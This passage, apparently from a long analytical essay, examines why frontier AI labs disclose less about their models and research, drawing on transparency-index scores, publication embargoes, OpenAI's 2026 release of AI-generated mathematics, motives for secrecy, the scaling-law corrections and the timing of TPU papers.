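| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Wan and colleagues give the size of six of the falls in a footnote that leaves out AI21 Labs, although they say elsewhere that its score also slipped. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts every fall other than those of OpenAI, Meta and Mistral at under ten points, so AI21 Labs lost between one and nine. Calling its loss d, the average change for the nine companies is

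(31 + 16 − 2 − 5 − 6 − 14 − 29 − 37 − d) ÷ 9,

which comes to between −5.2 and −6.1 points. The median company lost five or six points too, so the result does not depend on a few extreme cases.

The rest of the headline fall came from companies entering and leaving the index. Five of the fourteen companies scored in 2024, including Stability AI and Aleph Alpha, were absent in 2025. They had scored above the average, and excluding them lowers the 2024 average by about three points, to about 55. The nine remaining companies averaged 49 in 2025, a drop of five or six points. Four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged only 21.5, which lowered the overall average by about another eight and a half points, to 41.

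Wan and colleagues also prepared the reports for all four newcomers, which probably lowered those companies' scores. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Some facts, such as how a company divides its staff into teams, hardly ever become public unless the company volunteers them for the index. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test this, the researchers used six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone could find, such as code or weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much narrower, so both explanations seem partly right.

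The same problem affects two of the nine continuing companies. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025. Mistral's upstream score fell by 15 points, to zero. The other seven companies lost only one or two points on average, because large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset declines at the other five.

For a history of frontier labs, the scores of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic matter more than the overall average. Their average was 41 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's score fell 13 points while Anthropic's rose ten. The index started in October 2023, too late to record the sharpest change, because OpenAI and Google had already stopped disclosing the size and training compute of their best models.

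### The rise of 2024 and the new questions of 2025

The fall looks steep partly because the 2024 average was unusually high. It had risen 21 points in about half a year, on the same 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the increase to information that companies first made public in the reports they wrote for the index. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If each of these disclosures earned a point, the 2024 average without them would have been about 41, roughly the same as in 2025.

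These disclosures still counted as transparency because anyone could read the reports. Several companies disclosed the training compute and hardware of their flagship models for the first time. Others revealed less, for example by confirming that they had not employed people to create training data. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from new information. Companies would reveal a fair amount when researchers asked them directly, but the gains lasted only as long as the companies kept answering.

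Fourteen of the 19 companies contacted for the 2024 edition agreed to write a report (74%), compared with seven of 23 for 2025 (30%). One company that declined said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. Another considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The drop in participation is better evidence of a change in attitude than the average score, because it does not depend on how the indicators are worded. It is still imperfect evidence, because in 2025 the researchers also approached companies that had never taken part.

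Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. The researchers derived another 36 from old ones and wrote 55 from scratch. Some indicators became stricter. A company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but under the 2025 version it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. To claim that outsiders could reproduce an evaluation, it had to release the code and prompts.

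Other changes made points easier to get. The researchers asked for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all sources. A company that did not know a figure, such as the energy used in training, could earn a point by naming the supplier that did. A company that was forbidden by contract to disclose something could earn a point by explaining the obligation. Measuring the net effect of these changes would require scoring the 2024 reports again under the 2025 rules. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four members of the team, mentions the new criteria when it reports the fall from 58 to 40, but its headline does not.

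### Facts that companies stopped giving

The nine unchanged indicators allow a cleaner comparison, and Wan and colleagues use them to look for companies that stopped answering questions they had answered in 2024. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but no longer did in 2025. Mistral's 2024 flagship had open weights, but its 2025 flagship did not.

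AI21 Labs also stopped reporting its compute. In 2024 it reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship, about twice the compute of GPT-3, along with the energy used and a wide range for the carbon emitted. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model and instead pointed to its cloud suppliers' environmental programmes. Its description of the hardware also became vaguer. The earlier report listed 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's fourth-generation TPUs, while the later one listed "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. The company still had the third-highest score in 2025.

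Meta's compute disclosure is a less clear-cut example. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it used 16,000 A100 chips, but in 2025 it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours without the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression. But GPU-hours are more useful than a number of chips to outsiders estimating training compute, because they combine the number of chips with the time they ran. Meta's other omissions are harder to excuse. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and it no longer described the model's training stages or the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data.

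OpenAI explained in the GPT-4 system card how its reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, issue warnings and ban users. The o3 card has far less detail on this, even though policy is one of the areas where labs tend to disclose more.

Whatever one thinks of the average score, these cases show that companies withheld particular facts about their newer flagship models that they had disclosed for the models they described in 2024. Because the cases are only examples, they don't show how often this happened.

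### Counts of models released without code

The second project, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covers a longer period. The annual report takes its figures on models from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. For 2025, the list has 95 models that Epoch AI considers notable. Developers released 80 of them without training code and only four with open-source training code. The other eleven had code under restrictive terms or an unclear status. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had none, but by 2023 most had none.

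Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. This was the most common form of release, followed by publishing the weights for unrestricted use. Many developers let outsiders run a model but did not release the code that would let them repeat its training.

Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or a high number of citations, and this selection affects the trend. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models in 2025 and universities one, whereas universities had a larger share in earlier years. Since academics generally release code more readily than companies that sell models, part of the change since 2020 may reflect who builds notable models rather than a new policy at any one company. The citation criterion could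 add to this effect, because older papers have had time to gather citations and papers with usable code probably gather more of them, while recent models are more likely to be included for their abilities. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models, so the counts for past years change between editions.

Each model also counts once, whatever its importance. OpenAI alone had 19 of the 95, so one company's release policy considerably affects the total. The focus on notable models helps explain why the trend is the opposite of the one Coakley and colleagues found in conference papers, most of which do not introduce a leading model.

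### Why reported model sizes look flat

According to Stanford HAI, the parameter counts that developers report have stayed near one trillion for three years, beginning around 2023. Stanford HAI concludes that these counts probably understate the real growth in model size. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not report the sizes of their flagship models, which are among the most likely to be large, so reported sizes can stay level even if these models have grown. Figures for the amount of training data and the length of training runs have the same gap.

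The same report still shows training compute rising, because Epoch AI can often estimate it from other evidence when a developer withholds it. Rising compute does not prove that the undisclosed models are bigger, since a developer can use ten times the compute on a model of the same size by training it on ten times as much text. The total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model can also grow with little effect on compute. The flat line is best read as a sign of how few large developers still report model size, not of how large the best models are.

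### Papers published by each lab

There seems to be no reliable public count of the research papers that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish each year, which would be an obvious further test of disclosure. Stanford HAI counts AI publications by sector. Its worldwide total grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, when companies accounted for 11.5%. That share includes every company that publishes on AI, so it is weak evidence about the few that train frontier models.

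The report also covers the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Industry produced 17 of them in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024. The drop is consistent with companies becoming more guarded about their best research, but the numbers are small, and the 2024 list may still change as citations accumulate. The industry counts also exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Google's name was on seven of the 2024 papers, one more than the total credited to industry.

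Missing information about authors would make it hard to track each lab's publication count over time using the same database, OpenAlex. In 2024, the share of publications without a known country rose to 39%, probably because the records had become less complete. A lab's count could fall for that reason alone. The count would also miss most system cards and blog posts, where labs now announce much of their work. A steady count could also hide a decline in how much each paper reveals, which is the change that matters most here.

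## Why firms hold back research, and the internal rules they use

Publishing a method lets competitors use it for free. The leading AI companies of the mid-2010s still published because papers attracted staff, brought prestige and let outsiders improve the methods at no charge, and few of those methods earned money yet. Once chatbots brought in revenue, a company could lose sales by publishing its methods. Competition accounts for most of what the labs now withhold. Copyright lawsuits help explain why they don't disclose their training data. Fear of misuse is a good reason to keep model weights private, but a poor reason to withhold a model's size.

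### The gains and the cost

In his 2016 email to Musk and Brockman, Sutskever named recruitment as the main benefit of sharing research. Researchers build their reputations on papers that others can read and cite, so a lab that forbids publication has to offer them something else. Papers also show customers and investors that a company is good at the science.

When a company publishes an idea, outsiders may improve it, but the company can't count on profiting from their work. Albergotti gives the example of a simplified type of processor that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside for lack of a business use. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley heard of it and spent years developing it with government funding. Nearly every smartphone now runs on such processors, most of which are sold by companies other than IBM. Similarly, in AI, OpenAI built GPT on Google's Transformer, and Google then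 measured BERT against GPT.

Publishing a method can also increase sales of a company's other products. Google could describe BERT in full and still keep the users, data and computers behind its search engine. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that Meta could give its models away without undercutting its revenue because it did not sell access to them.

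Against these gains stands the lead that a company loses when rivals copy the method. It does better by publishing if

R + U + S > m × t,

where R is the value of recruitment and reputation, U the value of outside improvements, S the extra sales of other products, m the monthly profit that depends on being the only company with the method, and t the number of months of exclusive use that publication costs.

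The decision can depend on how much the method earns. As an invented example, suppose R and U are worth $2 million each and S is worth $1 million, for a total gain of $5 million from publishing. If the method earns nothing, m is zero and the company should publish. Now suppose the same method goes into a product and earns a profit of $3 million a month. Rivals would need ten months to discover it on their own, but only four with the paper. Publishing then costs the company six months of exclusive use, or $18 million, so it should not publish. The company would break even on publishing if the monthly profit were about $830,000.

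The same numbers explain the appeal of an embargo. If the company waits six months and then publishes, rivals finish copying the method in month ten, when they would have found it anyway. In general,

t = T − e − a, or zero if that is negative,

where T is the time rivals need to find the method themselves, e is the length of the embargo and a is the time they need to copy it from the paper. A three-month embargo would still cost three months of profit, or $9 million, but a six-month one costs nothing. Waiting does reduce the gains, since somebody else may publish first and take the credit. Even if they fell from $5 million to $3 million, the company would do better by publishing late than by publishing at once or never. Real companies have to guess T, and a cautious manager will guess high.

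Publishing safety research usually gives rivals little commercial advantage, because a method of testing for dangerous behaviour seldom wins customers. This fits with labs publishing long safety reports but few details about how their models are designed. A paper that makes a company's own product look bad hurts the company's reputation, which is a reason to withhold it even if no competitor could use the method.

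### Rules at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

Google tightened its publication policy early in 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its researchers could release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to build the findings into products, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Part of the reason was concern that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. The PaLM 2 report, released that May, did not give the model's size.

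The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had added a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The story, partly reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini look worse than other models. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

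DeepMind defended the changes, saying it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on the financial site Investing.com. The account of the rules comes mostly from unnamed staff, and nobody has published the policy or a count of the papers it delayed. But the reported length of the embargo makes commercial sense if competitors need most of a year to find a method themselves.

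Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that makes AI tools for science, called the policy the end of an era of openness. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she doubted that DeepMind would release another project like AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. Her company benefits from other people's open research, so she is an interested party. DeepMind had already held back the code for AlphaFold 3 when it described the program in *Nature* in May 2024. It supplied the code to academics six months later, after more than a thousand scientists had protested.

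Anthropic has given two reasons for its rule on publishing research that makes models more capable. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, it said it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. Less than a year later, it told Semafor that the reason was competition. Either reason could apply to a paper on a cheaper way to train models, so outsiders can't tell which one explains a given decision not to publish.

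Meta, which Albergotti described in 2024 as the one big company that stood out for its openness, tightened its rules too. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added a review before researchers at FAIR, its long-established AI laboratory, could publish. The change upset some staff, including Yann LeCun, the laboratory's chief scientist. Two months later, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release economic research about AI's harm to jobs. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. If Wired's sources were right, the motive was closer to public relations than trade secrecy, since a study of unemployment doesn't help a rival train a model.

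### OpenAI's mathematical results

In autumn 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to release a different kind of research, mathematics produced by its models. On 8 September it published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two weeks later OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence announced that the same unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company did not say which ones, and mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claims without proofs.

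AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, asked the profession what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that labs release significant results as soon as possible, in repositories that no lab controls. It asks labs to include the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost with each result. It also asks them to report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, because a list of successes doesn't show how often the method works. AGMAI preferred a stricter course, and asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use.

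On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. OpenAI left out the model's name and the prompts, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it also omitted the computing time for individual problems. The prompts matter because OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others could run the model.

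The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted or amended several of the papers within days. It also cites a colleague of the writer who judged one of them too unintelligible for any journal. Open access to a repository of 722 papers is of little use if experts cannot read them.

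OpenAI tried three ways of releasing research when it announced more results on 26 October. It published the new mathematics directly. For a computer science result, it released the raw output and asked outside experts to explain it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI gave the physics result only to a committee of five physicists and let them decide when to release it. That result was a claimed proof, 1,147 pages long, that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object.

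OpenAI said it had postponed publication until it could finish a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. It finished the Lean version for Yang–Mills on 16 October. In a statement quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), AGMAI replied that no scientific reason for delay remained and asked for everyone to have the same access.

The committee had a reasonable case for checking first, because a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that the theorem it proves is the one in the announcement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University had already found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thought the Lean version probably did solve the problem. *Proof by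 OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the claim, so the physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

The committee nevertheless ended the delay on 25 November and released everything it held, marked as unassessed. It said that a group should not both set and apply a policy on delays. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a fierce critic of the project, argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy had left misleading claims unchallenged. OpenAI had advertised a "unified completion of the Standard Model", but Woit found that the construction lacked the Higgs field, an essential part of that model. The committee had compared its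 delay to the few days that arXiv's moderators hold new papers, but a reader of Woit's blog pointed out that arXiv doesn't publish a paper's title and abstract during that time. Checking in private would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had kept the announcement private too.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company should not be "sitting on a major fundamental science discovery", and when asked whether it had unpublished ones, he answered, "We do. Of course," according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*. Reputation was at least part of the incentive to publish. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it put its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions worth a million dollars each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI could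 gain prestige by publishing what the model produced while keeping its design secret, whereas Google gained prestige in 2017 by publishing a design. If a lab can now impress people with its models' output, it has one less reason to explain how it built them.

### Competition

The timing and wording of the rules are good evidence that competition is the main motive. Google tightened its policy just after a rival's product embarrassed it, and DeepMind's embargo covers papers it considers "strategic", which is a commercial category. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Nathan Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its models in full. He wrote in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* that, if one accepts that leading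 labs will not release their weights, most of the downsides of transparency he had seen concerned corporate competition. Lambert campaigns for openness, but the labs themselves often cite competition too.

Firms can have reason to withhold even a single number. From a model's active parameter count and the price of the hardware, a rival can estimate what each answer costs to produce, and so how far it could cut its own prices before the other company lost money. A rival that knows how much compute a given result took to train can better decide whether to look for a better idea or buy more chips.

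Competition probably also helps explain why companies became secretive at nearly the same time. A lab can read its rivals' papers whether or not it publishes its own, so each does best if the others publish and it doesn't. When one lab stops publishing, the others get less in return for their own papers. They also have less need to offer publication as a perk, since researchers who want to publish have fewer places to work.

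Secrecy protects a lead less well than this account suggests, because researchers change employers and take what they know with them. If rivals find most methods within a few months anyway, T in the formula is small and the labs gain little by withholding them. Outsiders can't easily test whether rivals do, because they don't know which methods the labs have in common.

### Distillation by rivals

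Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that the first copies some of the second's abilities. It works especially well with written reasoning. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics contest. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

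American labs say that competitors copy their models on a large scale. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still copying American models. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures come from the labs' own investigations, and the labs compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

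Even if every accusation is true, distillation explains only a narrow part of the secrecy. Someone copying a model this way needs many of its outputs, but doesn't need to know its size, data or training compute. The threat is a good reason to show users summaries instead of a model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do, but it can't explain why OpenAI and Google stopped giving parameter counts in 2023. Summaries also seem to be an incomplete defence, because most of the exchanges Anthropic described would have taken place after it stopped showing Claude's reasoning in full.

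### Copyright

A developer that discloses its training data makes it easier for the owners of that material to sue. Fox Business mentioned this risk in 2023 as a possible reason for silence. In February of that year, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books, many of them pirated, as a source of training data. In July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, citing the paper to connect Llama to the pirated copies. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published eleven days later, described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

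Meta must have written most of the second paper before the suit arrived, so the suit can't have caused the change, though Meta's lawyers could have foreseen being sued. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books, even though the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. For a company that had downloaded pirated books, honestly listing its sources could cost more than revealing any technical secret.

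OpenAI may have had this motive before the lawsuits, since it was already vague in 2020 about the books it had used for GPT-3. Sutskever gave another explanation in March 2023, when he told The Verge that training data was a technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters.

Competition and copyright could both plausibly explain why labs don't name their data sources, but copyright is a weak reason to hide the total number of tokens. An author couldn't tell from a total of ten trillion whether a particular book was included. The labs withhold the total as well, so competition must account for at least some of the secrecy about data.

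### Misuse

OpenAI cited misuse as a reason to withhold research before it had much to sell. In its April 2018 Charter, it said it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Ten months later, it held back the full version of GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations.

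Many researchers thought the danger of releasing GPT-2 was exaggerated, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and released a model of the same size using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may mean the model was never dangerous, or that the nine-month delay gave people time to prepare. The replication does show that withholding a model delays others only briefly once they know roughly how to build it and can afford to.

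In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe list factors that affect whether publication helps attackers more than defenders: whether attackers could get the knowledge elsewhere, how well each side could apply it, how much effort would go into finding a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily it could spread. Computer security researchers often favour publishing software flaws because the maker can send a fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers should check whether this reasoning fits their own field before adopting it. A model that writes convincing lies exploits people's trust, which a software update can't fix.

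The answers to their questions depend on the item. Weights are dangerous to release if the model can do serious harm, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take them back. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti cites, makes the same case against open models. Knowing a model's parameter count doesn't help a fraudster. A detailed training method would help only someone with the money and chips for a large training run, which in practice means another company or a government.

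The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that more openness would mostly do good in the short term. In the long term, he thought, sharing code and scientific findings could leave several developers so close together near the arrival of very advanced AI that none could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. He considered openness about safety methods and a developer's goals more clearly beneficial. On this view, disclosing a parameter count or a training trick could be harmful because it narrows the leader's margin.

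The argument depends on the leader using its margin to be careful. A secretive lab may instead use it to sell more products, and outsiders who know little about its methods would struggle to object. Lambert fears a different danger, that powerful AI will concentrate economic and cultural power in a few companies, and he wants openness partly to prevent this. He also points out that thousands of academics could help study these models if they knew more about them.

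Sutskever defended OpenAI's secrecy in 2023 on grounds close to Bostrom's. He told The Verge that if AI was going to become "unbelievably potent", then making it open-source "just does not make sense", and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so freely. He had already anticipated in his 2016 email that OpenAI would become less open. But in the same interview he said that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for withholding GPT-4's details, including its size, though he expected that to change.

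### Which motive could explain each item

The table shows how the four motives apply to what the labs withhold. "Weak" means the motive could apply only through a long chain of events, such as Bostrom's race between developers.

| Withheld item | Competition | Distillation | Copyright | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Strong: rivals can copy it | No | No | Weak |
| Parameter count | Strong: it indicates running costs | No | No | Weak |
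| Names of data sources | Strong | No | Strong | Weak, except for hazardous material |
| Number of training tokens | Strong | No | Weak | Weak |
| Training compute | Strong: it indicates the budget | No | No | Weak |
| Training method and code | Strong | No | Weak | Moderate: well-funded attackers could use them |
| Weights | Strong: customers could run the model themselves | Strong: owners could generate unlimited outputs | Moderate: models can reproduce memorised text | Strong |
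| Number and type of chips | Moderate: suppliers often announce them | No | No | Weak |
| Raw reasoning | Strong | Strong | No | Moderate: it can contain harmful details |
| Unflattering test results | Strong: they can put off customers | No | No | Moderate: they can point attackers to weaknesses |

Competition is the only motive rated moderate or strong in every row, so it is the simplest explanation for the overall pattern. For the same reason, it is hard to disprove from that pattern alone. Better evidence would come from items that a lab would withhold for one motive but not for another. For example, a lab worried mainly about copyright could safely publish its parameter counts, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish them for their best models.

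### How outsiders corrected the scaling laws

Secrecy also prevents other people from finding a lab's mistakes. Four papers on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, show the harm this can do. They address whether a developer with a fixed compute budget should train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. The developer has to choose because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

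Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best number of parameters grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers took this as a reason to build enormous models. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were each trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

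Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a correction in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute.

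Applied to GPT-3, the new rule shows the scale of the mistake. If a model reads 20 tokens per parameter, its training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. Setting this equal to GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP gives

N = √(3.15 × 10²³ ÷ 120) ≈ 51 billion.

OpenAI could have used the same compute to train a model less than a third the size of GPT-3 on about a trillion tokens. That model would have cost much less to run and, according to DeepMind's results, predicted text better.

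The correction contained an error of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance in three ways. For one of them they fitted the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

in which L is the model's error, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. If one holds the product of N and D fixed and looks for the smallest L, the best N turns out to grow with compute raised to the power b/(a + b). DeepMind's published values, 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, give about 0.45. The other two methods gave about 0.5. The difference looks small, but for Gopher's compute this fit recommended a model of 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion that DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

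Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated the mismatch in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024). DeepMind had not released the results of its individual training runs, so the team recovered them from the points plotted on a chart in DeepMind's paper. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. When the team refitted the formula, the exponent rose to 0.51, in line with the other two methods, and the best model size for Gopher's compute was roughly 70 billion parameters. One of the DeepMind researchers then confirmed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early.

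Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed Kaplan's result on the way OpenAI lowered the learning rate during training. Later in 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and traced it instead to other choices, including how OpenAI had counted the compute in the network's last layer and how it had tuned smaller models.

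None of these groups could have done this if OpenAI and DeepMind had kept their formulas private. OpenAI's own researchers might have caught the first mistake, but a competitor published the correction more than two years later. The episode also shows why a company might prefer not to publish. DeepMind paid for more than 400 training runs, then told every rival how to get a better model from the same budget. In 2023 Google reported in its PaLM 2 paper that its own experiments agreed with DeepMind's rule, but it withheld the figures for PaLM 2 itself. OpenAI's scaling curve for GPT-4 gives outsiders even less to check because it has no absolute figures for compute. Even if they measured every dot on that chart, as Epoch AI did with DeepMind's, they would not learn how large a model to train.

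## What chip designers publish, and how late

Chip designers disclose more about their products than the leading labs do about their models, but often years late. Google has usually published its first detailed paper on a TPU one to three years after putting the chip into service. Nvidia, which sells its chips, describes them at about the time of launch but leaves out much of the internal design. Neither company has become nearly as secretive as the labs, though Google's newest TPU paper omits several facts that its earlier ones included.

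### What a full account contains

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a TPU or one of Nvidia's GPUs. A full account of one starts with its arithmetic units and the number formats they handle. Google's description of the first TPU, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), is a good example. The chip has a grid of 256 × 256 units, and in every clock cycle each unit can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total. The clock runs at 700 million cycles a second, so the peak rate is

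65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million cycles per second ≈ 92 trillion operations per second.

A chip gets near its peak only if data arrives fast enough. Readers therefore also need to know how much memory is on the chip itself, and the capacity and speed (or bandwidth) of the main memory beside it. Most later accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The first TPU had ordinary memory that delivered 34 billion bytes a second. At its peak the chip performed 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, so it had to use each byte it fetched about 1,350 times:

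(46 × 10¹²) ÷ (34 × 10⁹) ≈ 1,350.

Jouppi and colleagues gave the corresponding number for six of Google's applications, and four fell short. One used each byte only 64 times, so it could not exceed 5% of the peak. The team calculated that giving the TPU the faster memory of a contemporary Nvidia GPU would have tripled the rate it achieved in practice.

A full account also covers the links between chips, which matter because a large model uses thousands of them, and power consumption, which determines the cost of electricity and cooling. It includes the die size (the area of the silicon) and the manufacturing process, which affect the cost of making the chip, the instruction set (the list of commands the chip accepts), and measurements on real jobs, which show how much of the peak rate a user can expect. For the first TPU, Google gave the maximum power (75 watts) and the measured power under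 load (40 watts), and described the five main instructions out of about a dozen. It said only that the die was at most half the size of an Intel processor's.

On average, the TPU ran the six applications 15 to 30 times faster than that Intel processor or an Nvidia K80 GPU. Google compared it with chips available in 2015, when it installed the TPU, so the comparison was two years old when the paper came out.

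### How late Google's papers appear

Google announced the first TPU in May 2016 and published a paper on it in April 2017. It announced TPU v2, its first chip for training models, in May 2017. The first full paper on that chip, *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks*, appeared three years later, in 2020. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, June 2021) described a chip for running finished models. Google did not publish a paper on the related training chip until *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023). The latest paper, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), covers five generations of training chips.

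The lags in the table are approximate because the papers usually give only the year in which a chip entered service.

| Chip | In service | First detailed paper | Lag | What the paper measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 2015 | April 2017 | 2 years | Speed and power on six Google applications, against a CPU and a GPU |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | July 2020 | 3 years | Mix of networks running on Google's chips |
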